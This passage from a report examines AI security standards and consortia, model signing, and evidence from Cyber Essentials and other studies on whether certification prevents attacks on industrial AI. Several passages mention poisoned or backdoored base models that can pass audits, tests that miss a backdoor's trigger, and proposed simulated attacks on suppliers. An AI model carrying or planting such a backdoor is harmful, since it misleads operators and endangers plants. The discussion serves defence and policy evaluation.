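The Commission also checks the results. Seven of its officials follow the committee as non-voting observers, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems, including technical requirements at the wrong level of detail. After a standard is cited, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object to it. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, found no maladministration and judged the Commission's review meaningful, but encouraged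 the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness. Even the Commission cannot look up who employs the experts, because the committee's platform lists only the national body that appointed each one.

For the generator, a lack of plant operators on a committee may matter more. Neither count separates firms that sell AI from firms that run plants with it. A committee could balance industry and civil society perfectly and still include nobody who has restarted a turbine after a bad update. Utilities that want a duty to share test results, for example, would have to send someone to argue for it.

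### The consortia and their sponsors

| Organisation | What it produces | Who funds and governs it |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) | Guidance on AI security, including the signing of models | Corporate sponsors, with OASIS as host |
| Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) | Tools and specifications, including SLSA and the model-signing format | Mainly member companies, within the non-profit Linux Foundation |
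| OWASP | Free guides to software and AI threats, such as the AI Exchange | A non-profit foundation with income from members, sponsors and events; volunteers write the guides |
| MITRE ATLAS | A public catalogue of attacks on AI and ways to reduce them | MITRE, an American non-profit that works mainly for the US government |
| ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance | Training and guides that promote ISA/IEC 62443 | Member companies, within ISA |
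| Catena-X | Data-exchange standards and certification for the car industry | An association of carmakers, suppliers and software firms |

At some consortia, sponsors openly pay for influence. CoSAI's *Mission and Scope* says that anyone may contribute to the technical work, while sponsors can have representatives on the governing board and the technical steering committee. When OASIS (2024) announced the coalition, its premier sponsors were Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA and PayPal. A year later, CoSAI's *Coalition for Secure AI Marks First Anniversary* (2025) reported more than 45 partner organisations and named 11 premier sponsors. None of those sponsors was a utility or a maker of plant equipment.

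Several of CoSAI's sponsors also sit on JTC 21, the European committee. An outsider can see who sponsors CoSAI, but other interests are not guaranteed a vote there. National votes and a public enquiry give other interests a formal say in JTC 21's work, but an outsider cannot see who wrote the text. A buyer who distrusts supplier influence therefore has reason to be wary of both.

Industrial firms have more influence in the ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance, whose founding members include Schneider Electric, Rockwell Automation and Honeywell. The alliance promotes the 62443 series, but the ISA99 committee writes it, so an equipment maker that wants the series to cover model weights has to persuade the committee.

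Catena-X has the most direct power over firms. Carmakers such as BMW and Volkswagen belong to it, and a parts supplier whose customers exchange data through the network must accept its rules to take part. No law requires the supplier to join, but losing a carmaker's business could cost it more than a fine. The electricity industry has no equivalent network for failure predictors, so the power company has to put its demands in each contract.

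Consortium work also reaches formal standards through shared authors. Contributors to OWASP's AI Exchange have supplied material for both ISO/IEC 27090 and the European AI standards. Volunteers can publish a description of an attack within weeks, and a committee can later adopt the parts that have held up. Because the same people may write both the free guide and the paid standard, agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it looks.

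### Model signing on its way to the law

Model signing began with a few suppliers, with staff from Google, NVIDIA and the security firm HiddenLayer leading the project at OpenSSF. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of the tool on 4 April. The file format specification followed in June, with additional contributors from Red Hat, Intel, Meta, IBM and Microsoft, according to OpenSSF (2025).

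NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* dates the company's first signatures to March 2025, before version 1.0 of the format was released. By July, the format was part of NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle, a site where people share models and data, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025). CoSAI, which shares several backers with the project, then recommended the format to other organisations.

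Formal standards have adopted only part of the idea. ETSI wants others to be able to "verify the authenticity" of a model's components, but it requires only hashes, not signatures. Its specification came out in the same month as the signing tool, so the drafters could hardly have relied on the tool. However, they kept the wording when they promoted the text eight months later.

EU law is even less specific. Neither the Cyber Resilience Act nor the Machinery Regulation names a signature format for models, so each vendor could use its own method to meet both laws' rules on protecting software. The power company would then need separate software to check each vendor's files.

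A consortium format can become an international standard. ISO and IEC, for example, adopted the inventory format SPDX from the Linux Foundation. There appears to be no public plan to do the same for model signing.

Supporters of voluntary rules can point to this history. Suppliers agreed on a format and put it to use in about a year, faster than any legislature could have acted, and they can change it if somebody finds a weakness. A law prescribing a format in 2024 might have chosen a worse one. But voluntary adoption starts with the firms that care most. NVIDIA had signed its models for months before any standard required it, while a careless vendor has no reason to start until a customer or regulator insists. Together with the earlier evidence from software registries that mandates work, this suggests letting suppliers develop a tool first and requiring its use once it works. Model signing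 seems ready to be required in contracts and nearly ready to be required in standards. Backdoor detection is not ready for either, because nobody has made a test that is reliable for plant data.

### One international standard or several regional ones?

A vendor that sells monitoring equipment in 30 countries would like to follow one standard. ISO and IEC exist partly to make this possible, and JTC 21 can adopt their texts directly. The committee's chair told Corporate Europe Observatory that global companies want European standards to be as close as possible to international ones, and that many participants prefer best practice to enforceable requirements.

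The Commission tested how far this could go with ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for AI. It found the standard unsuitable for the AI Act's rules on quality management, because the two differ fundamentally in what they mean by "risk" and in what the management system is for. An organisation using ISO/IEC 42001 manages risks to its own objectives as well as to other people, whereas the AI Act covers harm to people's health, safety and rights. If a faulty failure predictor loses the vendor a customer, that loss is a risk under ISO/IEC 42001 but not under the AI Act.

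Europe therefore wrote EN 18286. According to adamleonsmith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the draft went to national bodies on 30 October 2025, and they had 12 weeks to comment and vote. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard in July 2026. A vendor that already holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may have to document a second quality system for its high-risk products, although much of the evidence should serve for both.

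Regional standards can fit local law and be adopted without waiting for worldwide agreement, but they divide a market whose components cross borders. If Europe, the United States and China each test the generator's base model differently, the lab that posted it for free is unlikely to put it through any of the tests. International agreement would be most valuable for the parts that don't depend on national law, such as the format of an inventory or a signature. Countries could then disagree about who must supply one without making the vendor produce three versions.

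### Overlap and the work of mapping it

Standards bodies often work without close coordination. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* warns that ISO/IEC committees work at different times and under separate mandates, so their concepts and controls may not agree. The problem is greater in a plant, where the vendor must combine AI standards with industrial ones.

ETSI lists related documents for most of its 13 principles, and counting those documents gives an idea of where its drafters looked.

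| Related document | Principles that refer to it |
|---|---|
| OWASP AI Exchange | 10 |
| Guidelines from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | 7 |
| MITRE ATLAS | 5 |
| Cisco's framework for responsible AI | 5 |
| Google's Secure AI Framework | 3 |
| Amazon's guide to adopting AI in its cloud | 2 |
| ISO/IEC 27001, the main standard for managing information security | 1 |

Volunteer and company documents appear more often in ETSI's reference lists than ISO's main security standard does, which suggests how much formal standards draw on the work of consortia. None of ETSI's 25 references is to IEC 62443. The lists cover only whole principles, so the vendor cannot use them to tell whether evidence for one clause will satisfy another. Portail Qualité lists JTC 21's overview of how the AI Act standards fit together as still under development.

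Nobody appears to have published measurements of what this overlap costs suppliers of industrial AI. As an illustration, suppose four customers each send a vendor 150 security questions based on different documents, and 100 questions on each list cover the same points in different words. The vendor writes 600 answers, 300 of which repeat earlier ones. A small vendor might otherwise spend that time checking its training records.

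A map that matches documents by topic could make things worse, because the same words can stand for different amounts of work.

| What the vendor prepares | ETSI standard | Cyber Resilience Act | G7 elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of components | Required, with their dependencies, but with no duty to share it | Required for top-level dependencies, and authorities can request it | Voluntary, and includes base models and datasets |
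| A hash of the model | Required for models that others receive | Not specifically required | Voluntary |
| A policy for reporting flaws | Required, and public | Required | Voluntary link to known vulnerabilities |

If a map marked the three component lists as equivalent, the vendor could send the power company the list it had made for the Cyber Resilience Act, even though that list need not name the base model. The G7 list could serve all three purposes, but a list that meets only the Act's minimum could not replace it. A useful map would record, for each pair of clauses, whether evidence for one is enough for the other, and in which direction.

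## Does following the standards prevent attacks?

To show that a standard prevents attacks, researchers would need to compare firms that follow it with similar firms that do not. If the standard works, the firms that follow it should have fewer incidents, detect them sooner or lose less money.

It is too early for a good comparison of this kind in AI security. ETSI adopted its standard in December 2025, and the European draft on AI cybersecurity is unfinished, so few suppliers can have followed either for long. The nearest evidence comes from ordinary cybersecurity, especially Cyber Essentials, a British certification scheme started in 2014. It requires five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, control of user accounts, malware protection and prompt security updates.

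### Fewer insurance claims

Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) cites official figures from 2022, in which certified organisations made 80% fewer cyber insurance claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. Later in 2024, a minister said certified organisations were 92% less likely to claim, and the UK government presented this as proof that the scheme works.

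Insurance claims are a good measure of harm because they usually involve a real loss. But two firms with the same policy can differ in many other ways, and the certified firm may have been more careful even before certification.

Suppose an industry has 500 careful firms and 500 careless ones, and a certificate has no effect on security.

| | Careful firms | Careless firms |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a breach in a year | 2% | 10% |
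| Firms that get certified | 400 | 50 |
| Breaches among certified firms | 8 | 5 |
| Firms that do not | 100 | 450 |
| Breaches among uncertified firms | 2 | 45 |

The 450 certified firms have 13 breaches, a rate of 2.9%, and the 550 uncertified firms have 47, a rate of 8.5%. Selection bias makes the certified firms' rate about two-thirds lower, even though the certificate is useless.

Selection bias would have to be very strong to explain the whole 80% gap. In this example, careful firms would need to be about ten times less likely to suffer a breach and nine times more likely to get certified. The scheme therefore probably has some effect, but we can't tell from these figures how large it is.

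Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders, and their answers are mixed evidence on whether certified firms would have been careful anyway. The firms rated how fully they would have adopted each protection without the scheme, and the averages ranged from 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10. If they were right, the scheme changed little. But the most common main reason for getting certified, given by 35%, was that government contracts required it, and firms that certify to win a contract are not necessarily unusually careful.

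The evaluation also surveyed 516 organisations that had never held a certificate, but it did not try to count attacks on them or on certificate holders. Among certificate holders, 8% had noticed fewer incidents since they began using the scheme to manage supplier risk, while 57% found this too hard to judge.

Comparing the same firms before and after certification has a different problem, because incidents can also fall for other reasons. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reports that the wealth manager St James's Place had around 80% fewer incidents after it required certification across its network of partner firms. The insurer Chubb's cyber claims from large firms in the UK and Europe fell from 5.29 per 100 policies in 2020 to 1.75 in 2025 (Insurance Times, 2026). Any measure such firms adopted in 2020 could therefore appear to have cut claims by two-thirds, even if it had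 no effect.

### When attacks lead to better security

Bias can also make security look harmful, because firms often buy protection after an attack. *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) compared 102 American organisations that had disclosed ransomware attacks with 102 others of similar size in the same industries. In 2018, before the attacks, both groups had products covering about 1.5 of five basic security functions. By 2022, the attacked organisations covered 2.4 and the others 1.9. Someone who saw only the 2022 data might conclude that security products attract attackers.

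Gandal, Moore and colleagues tried to correct for this in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*. They studied 993 Israeli firms that knew about a 2017 government security directive. In the raw data, firms with more precautions reported more incidents. Because the directive came out well before the incidents in the survey, the researchers then compared firms that said they had fully implemented it with firms that had not.

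Full implementers had 15.8 of 20 precautions on average, and 42% of them had dealt with an incident in the past year. The other firms had 14.7 precautions, and 49% had dealt with one. Before any adjustment for the type of firm, this implies an effect per extra precaution of

$$\frac{42\% - 49\%}{15.8 - 14.7} \approx -6 \text{ percentage points}$$

After adjusting for firm size, industry and internet use, the full analysis estimates that adopting six basic precautions cuts the yearly chance of an incident from 80% to 42% for the large firms most at risk.

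This is better evidence than the insurance figures, but it relies on the strong assumption that the precautions counted in the survey caused the entire difference in incidents. A firm that worked through a directive of more than 140 pages may also have had better staff, in which case the estimate is too high. Firms reported their own incidents, which included failed attempts as well as successful attacks.

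### Which protections seem to work

Other researchers have asked whether the Cyber Essentials protections would stop known attacks. Two sources report different results from a 2015 study of 200 software flaws. Pye Tait Consulting says the protections dealt with 99% of them. *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) says they dealt with 131, or about 66%. The difference may come from how partial protection was counted. In a similar study from 2019, the protections fully dealt with 69% of the relevant flaws and partly dealt with another 29%.

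Neither percentage is strong evidence about real attacks. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024), a review by two researchers affiliated with the cyber insurer Coalition, points out that the 2019 study assumed firms install updates promptly. The study also picked flaws at random, whereas attackers choose the ones that suit them, and only about 5% of flaws are ever exploited.

Badva and colleagues instead reconstructed 45 real breaches from a security company's reports and marked where a protection could have stopped the attacker. The five protections could have stopped most of the attacks at the start. Once an attacker was further inside, firms also needed measures such as backups and monitoring. These judgements were made in hindsight, and a sample of only breaches cannot show how often firms with the same protections avoided being breached.

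In the Coalition-affiliated review of 18 studies of real organisations, reducing the number of ways into a network was the most effective measure, followed by fast patching. In one insurance study, firms that hardened their systems, for example by switching off unneeded features, were 5.58 times less likely to make a claim. Requiring a second proof of identity at login had the weakest effect of the 11 measures in that study, although other research found that it cut break-ins to individual accounts by 99%. This difference may arise because firms apply the measure inconsistently, leaving a few accounts exposed.

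The review concludes that how a firm runs a protection matters more than whether it has one, so rules requiring specific protections are unlikely to reduce risk much. This is a serious problem for any standard that auditors check with yes-or-no questions. However, none of the 18 studies was a randomised trial, and most came from companies with something to sell.

### Evidence from power grids and control systems

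Toftegaard (2022) analysed how certification to the information-security standard ISO/IEC 27001 affects the technical security of Norwegian electricity grid operators. He predicted a clear improvement for small operators and a negative effect for large ones, but the results for those in between were inconclusive. Certification may give a small operator its first organised security programme, but it may lead a large one to divert skilled staff to documentation. The study did not examine how many attacks succeeded.

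There appears to be no public field data comparing attacks on plants or products certified to IEC 62443 with attacks on uncertified ones. Supporters of the standards argue instead from how attacks work. exida's *IEC 62443 Cybersecurity Certification Programs Have Matured* argues that engineers have documented the common attack patterns and developed a defence for each, and that the standards contain these defences. This argument is sensible for network zones but much weaker for poisoned models, against which the standards have no reliable defence. exida also has a financial interest in the argument because it sells certification.

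### How somebody checks compliance

The same claim of conformity can rest on very different amounts of checking.

| Method | How it works | What it could miss in the generator's failure predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | The vendor states that it conforms | Anything the vendor doesn't know or prefers not to mention |
| Reviewed self-assessment | At the basic level of Cyber Essentials, the organisation answers questions, its board signs off the answers and an assessor reviews them | Computers whose real settings differ from the answers |
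| Outside audit | An auditor examines records and interviews staff, as for ISO/IEC 42001 | A poisoned base model that passed through a well-documented process |
| Testing | An outsider tests the product, or a sample of the firm's computers as in Cyber Essentials Plus | A backdoor whose trigger is not among the tests |

ISASecure, a certification scheme based on IEC 62443, has separate certificates for industrial control components, whole systems and suppliers' development processes. Control Engineering, a trade magazine, lists better security and higher sales among the scheme's benefits. Certifiers such as Germany's TÜV NORD use part 2-1 of IEC 62443 for plant operators.

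An ISASecure certificate for the monitoring product could show that it checks who is logging in and verifies its updates, but not that the model recognises a worn bearing, because IEC 62443 has no such requirement. The scheme could add a requirement for this. According to the ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance, when the industry asked whether part 4-2 was enough for internet-connected devices, a team went through a sample of more than 200 existing papers, requirement by requirement, to find what part 4-2 lacked. A team could review the AI security documents in the same way.

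ETSI's method for assessing conformity with its AI security standard is a separate document, TS 104 216. Wired-Gov described it as still in development in January 2026, after ETSI had adopted the standard. Without an agreed method, each assessor has to decide what counts as enough, including which adversarial attacks to try. A buyer whose vendor claims conformity should therefore ask who assessed it, by what method and with which tests.

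Even a perfect assessment would leave some risk. ETSI warns in the standard that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" whatever controls a firm applies.

### What a certificate means after an update

If an assessor tests version 7 of the failure model and the vendor retrains it weekly, the plant could be running version 59 a year later. The test results apply only to version 7. A certificate for the vendor's development process is still relevant to version 59, but only as evidence that the process was good when the auditor visited.

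Cyber Essentials requires annual renewal, which suits firewalls and user accounts because they change slowly, but is a poor fit for a model with 52 versions a year. ETSI recommends retesting after a major update but doesn't define "major", so a vendor could call every retraining minor.

A more useful certificate would contain the hash of the tested model and state which changes to the model make the certificate invalid. The assessor could also approve a fixed set of tests based on recorded failures, with a minimum score. The vendor could then release a retrained model without a new assessment if it reached that score, and the assessor could repeat a few of the tests without warning.

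### Paperwork and vague requirements

Critics say that standards lead firms to produce documents instead of security, and Pye Tait Consulting's survey gives this some support. Of 53 organisations with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate but no Cyber Essentials certificate, 42% said they had only some of the five basic protections. An organisation can evidently pass a management audit without keeping its software up to date, for example.

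But completing the paperwork can also reveal real weaknesses. One large business told the evaluators that Cyber Essentials had alerted it to 500 or 600 untracked machines near the end of their supported life. The Coalition-affiliated review reports that organisations running unsupported software were 3.69 times more likely to make a claim. An inventory is worth the effort if somebody acts on it, so an auditor should check what the firm fixed as well as what it recorded.

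A related complaint is that two auditors could read the same requirement differently. ETSI requires "proportionate protections" where model weights could be confidential. One auditor might accept a password-protected server, while another might insist on encryption and separate keys. ETSI also lets operators consider cost and their own risk tolerance when choosing controls, so a firm that tolerates more risk can do less and still conform.

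Defenders of flexible wording can reply that no precise rule suits every plant. The weak results for login checks also suggest that a precise rule is easy to satisfy badly. A better solution is to keep the wording flexible and publish worked examples of what passes and what fails.

Certifiers could measure how consistent auditors are by having two of them assess the same product separately, then correcting for chance agreement. If each auditor passed 80% of requirements at random, the two would agree on 68% of them on average (0.8² + 0.2²), so an agreement rate of 70% would be barely better than chance.

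### Costs for small suppliers

Certification costs a small firm more in proportion to its sales. Suppose an assessment costs €40,000. A vendor with forty customers can recover that by charging each €1,000, but a start-up with two customers would have to charge each €20,000. The start-up may give up, even if its model is better.

Small firms certify less often than large ones. By April 2023, Cyber Essentials had certified about 31% of large British businesses but only 0.2% of those with fewer than ten staff. Cost may be one reason, but many tiny firms also never bid for a contract that requires a certificate. Because there are so many of these firms, overall take-up is low. According to The Record, fewer than 1% of eligible organisations held a certificate in February 2024. Some small businesses interviewed for *How Do Organizations Seek Cyber Assurance* (2022) relied instead on cyber insurance,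 which pays for part of the damage but doesn't show customers whether a product is safe.

A certificate can also save a small supplier money if customers accept it in place of their own checks. If forty plants each audited the vendor for €4,000, they would spend €160,000 in total, four times the cost of the single assessment. In Pye Tait Consulting's survey, 76% of certificate holders said the scheme reduced the work of proving their security to customers. The saving disappears if every customer demands a different certificate. Large buyers could help by agreeing on one and paying part of the cost for small suppliers.

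### Slow patching in plants

Fast patching is one of the best-supported protections, but many plants cannot do it. One of the insurance studies in the review found fewer claims among firms that fixed serious flaws within seven days. A power company may need more than seven days just to schedule an outage. Critics can fairly say that a standard written for offices will either be impossible for a plant to follow or have so many exceptions that it achieves little.

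However, the most effective measure in the review was reducing the ways into a network, and a plant can often do that without stopping a machine. In the July 2026 attacks on American water systems, for example, disconnecting the exposed controllers would have helped more than patching them. Plants can also patch selectively, because attackers never use most flaws. CISA publishes a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, which helps owners decide which patches justify an early outage. The 18 studies mostly cover ordinary business networks, so the ranking of measures may not hold exactly in a plant.

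### A study that would settle more

The Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* describes the lack of reliable outcome measures as a critical blind spot in American cybersecurity policy. A randomised trial would avoid selection bias by spreading careful and careless firms evenly between two groups. Researchers could recruit suppliers of industrial AI and offer a randomly chosen half of them money and expert help to meet ETSI's standard now, then make the other half the same offer a year later.

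Insurance claims are too rare for a small trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each half needs roughly

$$n = \frac{7.84\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

firms, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the proportions affected in each half. Chubb's mid-sized customers made about 1.5 claims per 100 policies in 2025. If the standard cut that to 0.75, the trial would need about 3,100 firms in each half for a year, far more than the number of firms that make failure predictors.

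Researchers could instead run simulated attacks with each supplier's consent. At unannounced times during the year, testers would try to slip in a harmless altered model file, mislabelled maintenance records, a backdoored base model and a retrained model that misses bearing wear. They would record whether the supplier noticed and how long it took to warn customers and restore a good version. If the standard raised the share of suppliers that caught a given problem from 30% to 50%, about 90 suppliers in each half would be enough to detect the difference.

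The researchers should compare all the suppliers that were offered help, including those that accepted it but never finished the work, with all those that were not. Counting only those that finished would reintroduce selection bias. Including everyone requires a larger trial. If only half of the suppliers offered help finished the work, the difference between the two groups would shrink from 20 percentage points to 10, and the trial would need about four times as many suppliers.

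Suppliers that volunteer for such a trial may be more careful than others, and simulated attacks may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. Insurers could partly make up for these problems by following the same suppliers and their customers for several years and comparing their claims. Large buyers could also require suppliers by contract to take part, which would bring in those that would not volunteer.
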